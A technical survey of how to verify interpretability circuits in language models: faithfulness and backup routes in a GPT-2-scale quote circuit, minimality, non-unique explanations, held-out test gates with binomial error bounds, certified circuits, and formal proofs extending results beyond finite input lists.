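C denotes the circuit, P the reference program, M the full model, and M∖C the full model with the circuit deleted. Each claim has its own search for counterexamples.

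| Claim | What to search for in D |
|---|---|
| The circuit matches the program | An x with d(C, x) ≠ P(x) |
| The circuit matches the full model | An x with d(C, x) ≠ d(M, x) |
| The model needs the circuit | Two prompts that differ only in their opening quote and that M∖C still answers correctly |

The search for a backup uses pairs because one correct answer is weak evidence of a backup. D contains 640 prompts of each quote type, so a model that had lost all information about the opening quote and always answered "double" would still be right on 640 prompts. If the model answers both members of a pair correctly, the quote's type must still be affecting its output.

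Here, a circuit is faithful to the model if it matches the model on every input in D, not just on average. Somani distinguishes faithfulness from equivalence with the reference program, and notes that a circuit chosen only to match that program need not be the model's own mechanism. The two conditions can conflict. When Somani installed the programs in heads 7.11 and 9.0, the model answered 23 of the 1,280 prompts wrongly before calibration, so any circuit that matches the reference program throughout D must disagree with that model on those 23 prompts.

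After calibration, the model answers all 1,280 prompts in D correctly, so it agrees with the circuit on every one. Somani proved the circuit's answers correct in exact arithmetic but checked the model's by running it in floating point. The check covered every prompt, so it doesn't rely on sampling, but rounding could still affect the result if any of the model's margins are very small.

### What the two candidate tokens hide

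All three searches use the projected decision, which compares only the two quote tokens. Suppose the model gives "double" a logit of 2 and "single" a logit of 1, while the circuit gives them 5 and −1. The decisions agree, although the gap between the logits is 1 in the model and 6 in the circuit. Some other token might also outrank both quotes, and Somani explicitly does not claim equivalence over the full vocabulary.

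Checking whether the circuit scores a quote token above every other token in the vocabulary would take little compute. The circuit's last step is linear, so the check needs one dot product for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens on each prompt, or about 64 million in total. Matching the model's entire output would be much harder, because the circuit would have to reproduce what the rest of the network contributes to every other token's score.

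Work by Hadad and colleagues illustrates the difference in size. They searched for circuits in a 34-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and tested candidate circuits on sample images.

| What the circuit had to preserve | Average number of neurons |
|---|---|
| The winning digit's lead over the runner-up (at least half of it) | 5.2 |
| The right digit's score, to within 2 | 12.6 |
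| All ten scores, to within 4 | 25.6 |

The lead over the runner-up is the closest of these to a projected decision. Preserving it took about a fifth as many neurons as preserving all ten scores, even with a fairly loose tolerance for the scores.

### The causal audit

Somani tested whether the model depends on the circuit by deleting parts of the normalization-free model before inserting any programs. With heads 7.11 and 9.0 deleted, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Deleting the whole selected circuit reduced that to 710, only 70 more than a model that always gives the same answer would get.

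So the original model already had a backup for the two heads on 98.1% of the prompts. Retraining the whole model, which had left the installed programs removable, only extended this backup to the remaining 24 prompts.

The drop from 1,256 to 710 suggests that the backup relies on other parts of the selected circuit. But deleting early components can also damage a model's behaviour in general, and measuring the effect on ordinary text would show whether that happened here. Somani reports such a measurement for an earlier, accidental lesion of the selected circuit. Perplexity stayed within the allowed budget, at 25.46, while agreement on the quote task fell to 93.75%. That damage was fairly specific to quotes, but the lesion was evidently much milder than the one in the audit.

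The audit also shows that the uncalibrated programs corrected only one of the 24 prompts that the backup gets wrong. The model's 23 errors before calibration were all among those 24, and calibration fixed them. Because calibration can't affect the model that remains when the programs are deleted, that model still gets 1,256 prompts right. The calibrated model therefore needs its two programs, taken together, on only 24 prompts.

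Somani had planned to require that each program head be individually necessary. Head 9.0 failed this requirement because deleting it changed no decisions. Somani openly changed the requirement, arguing that calibration shouldn't create a dependence that the frozen model never had. The final circuit leaves out head 9.0. Deleting head 7.11 does reduce the circuit's score to 640, but only when the circuit runs without the backup.

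The heads can contribute to the model's answer even when there is a backup. Suppose the heads add 2.0 to the margin for the right quote and the backup adds 1.5. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so comparing decisions would miss their contributions, but comparing margins would detect them. Decisions are still what matter to someone who wants to control the model, and deleting these two heads would fail to stop the original model from choosing the right quote on 98.1% of the prompts.

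### Could a formal search have found the backup?

Somani had earlier expected formal search to expose any bypass by returning a concrete counterexample. The equivalence query can't do this because its variables describe only the input and the circuit, not the rest of the network. The query would be the same, and still unsatisfiable, however many backup routes the model had. The edge-necessity query can't expose a bypass either, because it deletes edges from the circuit and not from the full model.

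Somani's expectation is reasonable if the researcher writes a different query. The pair search in the table above is a bypass query, and any pair it returns is concrete evidence of a backup. On a finite list, this search doesn't need a solver. The audit ran the model with the heads deleted on every prompt. If the 1,280 prompts form 640 pairs, the 24 errors affect at most 24 of them, so the model still answers at least 616 pairs correctly.

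Proving the same thing with a solver, or searching a domain too large to list, requires encoding the full model. The three-edge circuit contains only one of the model's twelve MLPs and no learned query–key products, yet the monolithic encoding took over eight minutes per prompt. The full model has 142 attention heads that still use such products.

Folding the full model one prompt at a time would avoid the branches, since sparsemax and LeakyReLU turn fractions into other fractions. But each attention layer multiplies queries, keys and values, so the fractions could roughly triple in length at each layer. After twelve layers, they could be half a million times their original length.

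### Letting the rest of the network vary

Hadad and colleagues do include the full model in their queries, which is possible because their networks are small. Their guarantee for varying outside activations is called patching robustness. The circuit runs on an image x, while the neurons outside it take the values they have when the full model runs on a nearby image z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in a chosen region around x, the circuit's score for the right digit stays within a tolerance of the full model's score on x.

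On MNIST, circuits found by setting outside neurons to zero passed this check in 58.0% of cases, and circuits found by setting them to average values passed in 55.7%. These percentages exclude the 12% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Certified circuits passed in 100% of cases by construction, because the search removed a neuron only after proving that the guarantee would still hold. They were also slightly smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. But finding one took about 12 minutes, while the other methods took a fraction of a second.

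The pass rates depend heavily on the size of the region. For circuits found with zeros, reducing the radius from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the rate to 87.0%, and increasing it to 0.05 cut the rate to 1.2%. So a circuit that works when the neurons outside it are set to zero may fail when they take values the model actually produces. Somani's GPT-2-scale proof uses zeros throughout and doesn't cover this case.

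A circuit can be certified for a small region even if it contributes little to the answer, because when z is almost identical to x, the neurons outside the circuit keep almost their normal values and can still supply most of the answer. At a radius of zero, even an empty circuit would pass. Accordingly, the average certified circuit grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. In a related experiment, one search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. For quote closing, a useful patching test would need to include activations from prompts with the other type of quote, so that the rest of the network pushed the output towards the wrong answer.

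### Necessary edges and minimal circuits

Even a proof that every edge is necessary leaves open whether a smaller circuit would do. The earlier XOR example, in which two copies of x<sub>1</sub> cancel out, is part of a larger network that Hadad and colleagues use to separate four grades of minimality. The network has six components:

v<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> = v<sub>5</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>6</sub> = 0.

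The XOR of all six is x<sub>2</sub>, and a circuit works if it also gives x<sub>2</sub> on every input.

| Grade | Requirement, besides working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>3</sub> |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it works | v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> |
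| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere in the network works | v<sub>1</sub> |

Local minimality, the grade that matches edge necessity, has the same weakness outside XOR. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x on inputs from 0 to 1 needs neither ReLU, but deleting only one of them gives the wrong output.

The circuit made of v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>4</sub> shares no component with the circuit made of v<sub>1</sub>, yet both reproduce the network exactly. Cardinal minimality selects v<sub>1</sub> because it is smaller. Its size is a reason to prefer it as a description, but not evidence that the network depends more on v<sub>1</sub> than on v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>4</sub>.

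The stronger grades also take more work to establish. In a graph with 2,041 possible edges, like the one Senthil Kumar uses for GPT-2 Small, a binary search needs about 11 checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Reaching local minimality by repeated passes could take about 2.1 million checks.

One pass through the edges guarantees subset-minimality if adding a component can never break a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. The XOR network lacks this property because v<sub>1</sub> works alone but v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> together don't. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by requiring a circuit to work for every combination of values that the components outside it could take. Those values include each component's true value, so adding a component to the circuit leaves only combinations for which the circuit already worked.

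Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If deleting a set of components breaks the full model, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that set. The lower bound is the size of the smallest selection that includes a member of every such set, and if that selection works as a circuit, it is cardinally minimal. On the MNIST network, checking only sets of up to three neurons already took thousands of verifier calls per image.

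In the causal audit, deleting heads 7.11 and 9.0 causes 24 errors, so the two heads seem to be one such set. Some smaller circuit without either head could still be right on all 1,280 prompts, though, because zero ablation isn't monotonic. If it were, every circuit that is right on all the prompts would contain at least one of the two heads.

### When several explanations pass

On the toy quote circuit's domain, the first-quote, last-quote and more-common-quote rules always agree, so proving that the circuit follows one of them there proves that it follows all three. Two extra strings are enough to tell the rules apart. On `"''`, only the first-quote rule gives "double", and on `""'`, only the last-quote rule gives "single". The circuit outputs "single" for the first string and "double" for the second, so it agrees with the more-common-quote rule on both.

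Testing more strings can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such mechanisms are in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.

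The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits overlap and aren't 85 separate mechanisms. But Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They tested two different algorithms for XOR by changing those steps and checking that the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map one or the other onto the network.

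The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off after four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These were toy networks, but similar results have since come from language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect them. A circuit's output is roughly the sum of its components' contributions, and the number of subsets of components grows so fast that some very different ones must have nearly equal sums, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. If the decision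 has some margin, a nearly equal sum doesn't change it.

The amount of ambiguity may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pre-trained language models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It also describes a very sparse circuit that Chen and colleagues found earlier, in which no single edge is indispensable. Such a circuit would fail a test of edge necessity even though it performs the task.

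Conversely, one circuit can cover several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles differently, and standard discovery methods returned a single faithful circuit for both. A quote circuit that is right on all of D might likewise use one method for short prompts and another for long ones.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it is only used to predict a model's answers, several explanations can work equally well. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to know why the model gave an answer, or to remove a behaviour by editing the circuit, because another circuit may still produce that behaviour.

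### Checking the steps in between

One way to narrow the choice is to test an explanation's internal steps as well as its final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four axioms for this. They divide the model into a sequence of steps and require the explanation to have the same number of steps. They also need two translations, one from the model's activations to the explanation's symbols and one from symbols back to activations.

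| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The model's translated state after step *i*, and the explanation's state after its own first *i* steps |
| Component equivalence | The model's translated state after step *i*, and the result of applying the explanation's step *i* to the model's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's final output before and after the explanation takes over the first *i* steps |
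| Component replaceability | The model's final output before and after the explanation takes over step *i* alone |

The prefix axioms exist because small errors in separate steps can add up. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from some distribution, and Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test data. On a finite domain, a researcher could instead check every input and require ε to be zero. Equivalence with the reference program covers only the last step of prefix equivalence.

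Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. In their explanation, the first layer collects the formula's clauses. In the second, 34 neurons test assignments of true and false to the variables, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which account for satisfying assignments that make a neuron less active.

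| Upper bound on the error rate | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| State of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |

The simple lists predict the model's answers better but its internal state much worse. A researcher who compared only final answers would choose the less accurate description of the mechanism.

The axioms depend on the translations being simple. If a model stores 1/x where the explanation has x, a translation that computes reciprocals makes the two agree. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that with unrestricted translations, the axioms can't distinguish explanations that have the same inputs and outputs, and they suggest allowing only linear translations. For their own results, they had to set active neurons to 2 when turning symbols back into activations, well above the 0.5 threshold that counted as active. With the decision trees,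 replacing the first two steps without this adjustment changed the model's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas.

Backup routes are also a problem for the axioms. If two components carry the same information, a wrong description of one may pass the replacement tests because the other still supplies the right value. Palumbo and colleagues propose replacing several components at once, but say that their current version of this test can't be run efficiently.

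The natural explanation of the GPT-2-scale quote circuit is that MLP 0 encodes the type of quote and the program head copies it. Somani's four properties don't test what MLP 0's output represents. A researcher could look for a linear translation that reads the quote's type from that output, and check it on all 1,280 prompts. They could then replace the output with one fixed vector for each type and see whether the circuit's answers stay the same. In the full model, they would have to disable the backup route first, because it could hide a mistake in the description of the program head on up to 1,256 prompts.

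## Testing the claim on inputs outside the list

A proof that a circuit follows a rule on every input in D implies nothing about any input outside D. The search for counterexamples requires x to belong to D, which excludes all other inputs. Someone could change the circuit's answers outside D so that all of them were wrong, and the query would still be unsatisfiable.

The toy quote circuit shows that a correct proof can leave out inputs where the circuit fails. The circuit provably matches the first-quote rule on the 24 three-character strings with exactly one quote mark, but it breaks the rule on 8 of the 56 three-character strings with at least one.

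| Quote marks in the string | Number of strings | Strings where the circuit breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One (the domain D) | 24 | 0 |
| Two | 24 | 6 |
| Three | 8 | 2 |

The circuit answers "double" unless single quotes outnumber double quotes, so it is wrong when a string has one quote of each type and the single quote comes first, as in `'"a`. There are six such strings, because the letter can be a or b and can go in any of three positions. The circuit also fails on `"''` and `'""`, where the type of quote that comes first is in the minority. In total, it is wrong on 8 of the 32 strings outside D.

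### Three rounds of fresh prompts

Testing a circuit on new inputs can provide evidence about them, but not proof. A fresh gate is a set of test inputs that nobody looks at while choosing the circuit and that the researcher uses only once. Before building the program-based quote circuit, Somani used fresh gates to test quote and bracket circuits extracted from the trained GPT-2-scale model. The pilot used 16 repeated templates and had no gate. The three rounds that followed were more careful.

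| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuits | Fresh gate | Quote circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

In round A, the bracket circuit was right on all 256 development prompts used to choose it but wrong on nine of 256 new prompts. Using twice as many prompts to choose the circuit in round B cut the errors to one. For round C, Somani changed the selection rule and registered the change in advance. The new rule prioritized the largest worst-case margin instead of the smallest circuit, and used the number of edges only to break ties.

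The new rule produced a perfect bracket score, but the circuit had 340 edges and 158 nodes, including all 144 attention heads. The heads, the twelve MLPs, the embedding and the logits add up to 158, so the circuit seems to have kept every node in the model. We can learn very little from it about where the model handles brackets. The quote circuit was much smaller, with 17 edges, but it got one double-quote prompt wrong.

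Closing a quote and closing a bracket take the same basic steps of finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference in circuit size to how the model spreads the two behaviours over its components, not to the difficulty of the tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one extraction method, and another method might find a smaller bracket circuit.

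The way researchers score circuits can also lead them to choose one that does badly on held-out prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured its performance on separate prompts. On a task of completing a range of years, the better-scoring circuit performed worse in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts. When they used zeros instead, it performed worse in 53.4% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 percentage points in those pairs.

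The new prompts were not the main problem there. Geng and colleagues always measured held-out performance with replacement values from other prompts, which puts a score based on zeros at a disadvantage. Restoring some of the full model's signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. Somani used zeros both to choose the circuits and to test them, so this mismatch doesn't affect the gate scores. Those scores also don't show how the same circuits would do with other replacement values.

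### Why a gate works only once

After each round, Somani moved the gate's prompts into the development set and generated new ones for the next gate, so the development set grew from 256 prompts to 512 and then 768.

A test set gives a fair estimate only if the researcher didn't use it to choose the circuit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain how the estimate stops being fair when earlier test results influence later choices, because the researcher starts to fit the test set as well, even without training on it.

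A simple case is trying many circuits and reporting the best. Suppose a circuit fails on 1% of all prompts. It has a 7.6% chance (0.99<sup>256</sup>) of making no errors on 256 random prompts. If a researcher tries 20 such circuits, and their errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The researcher could then report 256 out of 256 for a circuit no better than the other 19.

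If the researcher fixes all 20 circuits beforehand, a standard correction for multiple tests accounts for this. Correction is harder when someone designs a new circuit after seeing which prompts the last one got wrong, because nobody can list the circuits that other results would have led to.

Dwork and colleagues offer several ways to reuse a test set safely. In one, the researcher queries the test set through an algorithm that reveals very little about it. If the test score is close to the development score, the algorithm only confirms that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. This works well for average accuracy, but the noise could easily hide a single error in 512, and one error is enough to refute a claim of exactness. When a program can write new prompts with almost no effort, it is simpler to replace the old gate with a new one.

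### What a clean gate says about the failure rate

Suppose a circuit fails on a fraction p of the prompts that a generator produces. The chance that n independent random prompts contain no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For n = 512, the limit is 0.58%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run of 512 inputs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives this formula and notes that it is close to 3/n for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that the risk is zero.

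With one failure, the limit is the value of p at which zero or one failures would together have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> = 0.05.

For n = 512, this gives 0.92%. If we treat the gates in round C as random samples, the bracket circuit fails on at most about 0.6% of prompts and the quote circuit on at most about 0.9%. The one error shows that the quote circuit is not always right, but it only slightly changes the estimated failure rate. For the earlier bracket circuits, the upper limits on the failure rate are about 6% in round A and 1.8% in round B.

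The perfect quote scores in rounds A and B are also weaker evidence than they look. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 200 would pass a 256-prompt gate about 28% of the time. The three quote results shouldn't be combined into one error in 1,024, because Somani chose a circuit again in each round, and each gate tested only that round's circuit.

Ruling out small failure rates takes many tests. Showing that a circuit fails on fewer than one prompt in a thousand takes about 3,000 sampled prompts with no failures, and showing that it fails on fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million.

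### What the limit depends on

These limits assume that the researcher fixed the circuit before the test and drew the prompts independently at random. Somani's gates meet the first condition. The second is an assumption, because the prompts come from a deterministic generator. The generator ignores the model's outputs, but that doesn't make its prompts a random sample. One remedy would be to freeze the circuit before picking a random seed to generate the gate.

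Prompts built from the same template may also succeed or fail together, in which case 512 prompts give less evidence than 512 independent tests. The effect is extreme in the pilot, where a clean score would give a limit of 2.3% if all 128 prompts were independent, but 17% if only the 16 templates were.

Even a random sample gives no information about prompts that the generator doesn't produce. If we drew 512 strings at random from the toy's domain D, the circuit would get them all right, and the 0.58% limit on the failure rate would be correct for strings with exactly one quote mark. But over all 56 strings with at least one quote mark, the failure rate is 14%.

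Circuits in language models can have the same problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the researchers wrote several versions of the same task, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of versions did both circuits work on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

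One task gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Both sets of questions belong to the same task, but a limit calculated from the first would be badly misleading for the second.

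Other changes make much less difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits for copying a sequence transferred well between common and rare tokens. In every tested model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A researcher therefore has to test the kinds of variation that matter for the claim.

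### The 1,280 prompts in the final proof

Somani built the final domain D by combining round C's 768 development prompts with its 512 gate prompts. The final circuit is right on all 1,280, but Somani fitted it to those same prompts, so the 0.23% limit that the formula gives for n = 1,280 would be meaningless. A lookup table of the 1,280 answers would also get a perfect score, but it could fail on any other prompt.

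There is some reason to think calibration didn't simply memorize the answers. Somani first adjusted only two numbers, an overall gain for each program head, and both the full model and the circuit then answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. Two numbers leave little room for memorization. But the proof concerns a later version with fully retrained value and output matrices, and Somani had chosen the programs using the same prompts. Somani therefore makes no claim about how the circuit performs on other prompts.

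A researcher could test the final circuit on new prompts, and folding 3,000 of them would take about two minutes. If the researcher drew them at random and the circuit got them all right, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.1% of the prompts from that generator.

Somani reports one failure outside D, a counterexample the solver found in an older, synthetic set of inputs with at most three tokens each. This doesn't conflict with the proof, because the input isn't one of the 1,280 prompts, but the claim would be false if extended to all inputs. We can't infer from it how common failures are, because a solver searches for failures and will find one even if it is extremely rare.

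### Would slightly different data have led to the same circuit?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report that small changes to the input data or settings used for discovery can also produce very different circuits. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works with any discovery algorithm and finds components whose selection doesn't depend on a few particular examples.

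1. Delete each example from the discovery dataset with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Keep a component if there is strong statistical evidence that it appears in more than a fraction τ of runs. Rule it out if there is equally strong evidence that it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

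The guarantee covers any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log q, rounded down.

The formula holds because an edit can affect a run only if the run keeps the edited example. With r edits, the chance that a run keeps none of them is q<sup>r</sup>, so the edits can change the result in at most a fraction 1 − q<sup>r</sup> of runs. In the image experiments, q was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. One edit can therefore affect at most 40% of runs, and a component that appeared in more than 95% will still appear in more than 55%. Two edits could affect 64%, and the component might then no longer appear in a majority of runs, so r is 1.

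Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof shows only that the component keeps its majority of runs. A component that drops from 95% of runs to 56% still has a majority but no longer meets the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited dataset could leave it out.

The reported certificates for GPT-2 Small cover up to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. The largest radii, from 42 to 59, need q = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and no prompts at all in about 37% of runs. If the algorithm doesn't select a component when the dataset is empty, that component can appear in at most 63% of runs, far below the thresholds of 85% to 95%. These certificates therefore depend on what the software does when it has no data. The certificate for nine edits on indirect object identification is more meaningful, because its runs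 kept about five prompts on average and were almost never empty.

The method also produced smaller circuits. On indirect object identification, the certified circuit matched the ordinary one's perfect score on held-out prompts with 58% fewer edges. On a harder version with distracting clauses added, the certified circuit scored 91%, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. But Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of q and τ and a range of circuit sizes, then reported the best result for each set of test prompts. The test prompts were therefore not an independent check, and this selection may account for some of the six-point gap.

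In their image experiments, the certified circuits scored 94% on one set of difficult photographs, while the full model scored 7%. These scores don't show that the circuits behave like the model, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

Stability is also different from correctness. A discovery algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would earn a certificate for any number of edits, however bad the circuit was. An unstable circuit can still be right. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, even repeated searches on the same kind of data produced some of the interchangeable circuits.

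## Arguments that extend a result beyond the list

If the inputs are short enough, a computer can run a small model on all of them. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are 64<sup>4</sup> sequences of length four, or about 16.8 million. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time. The number of full-length inputs, 50,257<sup>1,024</sup>, has 4,815 digits, which is far too many inputs for any computer to list.

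To prove a result for inputs beyond the list, a researcher must also prove a premise that connects those inputs to the checked ones, such as "each token adds its own separate term to the result" or "the circuit has at most three internal states". If the premise is only plausible, so is the extended result.

### Splitting the calculation into parts

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, which the team trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and each bound covers all 16.8 million possible sequences. The proofs combine a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture.

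The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It takes about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

A much shorter proof uses the structure of the model. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to, and their order hardly matters. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 25, and we want to know whether the right answer, 40, scores higher than some particular wrong answer. Softmax divides every attention weight by the same positive total, so multiplying through by that total doesn't change which answer wins. It turns 40's lead over the wrong answer into a sum with one term per token. Suppose the largest number and the final number together contribute 10 to the lead, each 12 contributes −3, and each 7 contributes 1.

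| Sequence | Scaled lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 12, 40, 12, 25 | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 |
| 7, 40, 7, 25 | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 |
| 12, 40, 7, 25 | 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 |

The model's lead on the mixed sequence is the average of its leads on the two simpler sequences, so if it is right on both of those, it must also be right on the mixed one.

Gross and colleagues call a sequence "pure" if it contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. There are at most 64<sup>3</sup> (262,144) ways to choose these numbers, which is why they call the proof cubic. It takes about 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force. The reduction grows with the length of the input. There are about a billion billion sequences of ten numbers, but still at most 262,144 choices of three numbers, although the proof would have to consider more ways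 of repeating them.

The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee, an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. To see why, suppose each 12 contributes −6 instead of −3. The lead on 12, 40, 12, 25 is then −2, so the model gets that sequence wrong. The lead on the mixed sequence is 5, so the model gets it right, but the proof doesn't cover it because one of the pure sequences failed. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers. On average it leaves about 787,000 sequences unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong.

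The cubic proof can still support a claim about every input in a smaller domain. A researcher could define D as the sequences whose related pure sequences all passed, and the model would be provably right on every sequence in D.

Even shorter proofs, with about 2<sup>21</sup> operations, find the worst case for different parts of the model separately and add the results. This can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 to the lead on input A and 10 on input B, while another contributes 10 on A and 0 on B. The lead is 10 on both inputs, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. This raised the accuracy guaranteed by one of these proofs from 34.9% to 70.2%.

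Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually stronger for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the description leaves something out. It can also arise because the proof has to assume that small errors combine in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and made this assumption, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They expect this problem to be serious in networks with many layers.

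A similar decomposition might extend the GPT-2-scale proof by Somani. In the three-edge circuit, MLP 0 processes the embedding at each position separately, and the program head reads from positions chosen by a symbolic rule. If the rule selects a single position, the circuit's answer should depend only on the token there and its position in the prompt. Two possible opening tokens and 1,024 positions would give 2,048 cases to check, not many more than the 1,280 prompts in D. These cases would cover every prompt in which the rule selects one of those tokens, whatever the other tokens are.

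Somani doesn't make this argument. Completing it would also require a proof that the rule selects the right quote mark, and the result would still apply only to the circuit. The full model also uses the rest of the prompt.

### Proofs for every length

The equivalence proof for the toy quote circuit holds for strings of any length that contain exactly one quote mark. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) automate proofs of this kind for C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use to study what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, and compare the counts.

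Their main example decides whether a string of square brackets is balanced. It has four rules, which the program evaluates at every position:

1. Opens is the number of `[` symbols so far.
2. Closes is the number of `]` symbols so far.
3. Violation is true if Closes is greater than Opens.
4. Balanced is true if Violation has never been true and Opens equals Closes.

The program accepts a string if Balanced is true at the end. On `[]][`, it gives these values:

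| Symbol | Opens | Closes | Violation | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| `]` | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| `]` | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the earlier violation.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable takes a new value at each step. A count becomes its previous value, plus 1 if the current symbol matches. They then use Kind2, a model checker that relies on SMT solvers, to try to prove that a property holds at every step for every possible input.

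Induction can prove a claim for strings of every length with a finite amount of work. Suppose we want to prove that the bracket program accepts only strings of even length.

1. After one symbol, Opens + Closes is 1, which is the length of the string so far.
2. If Opens + Closes equals the length at one step, it also does at the next, because each new symbol raises exactly one of the counts by 1.

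So Opens + Closes equals the length of every string. When the program accepts a string, Opens equals Closes, so the length is twice Opens and therefore even. A solver can easily check each step because it involves only a few variables, but together the steps cover infinitely many strings.

Jiang and colleagues compare two programs by giving both the same input and checking whether their answers ever differ at the end of a string. If the answers can differ, Kind2 returns a string on which they do.

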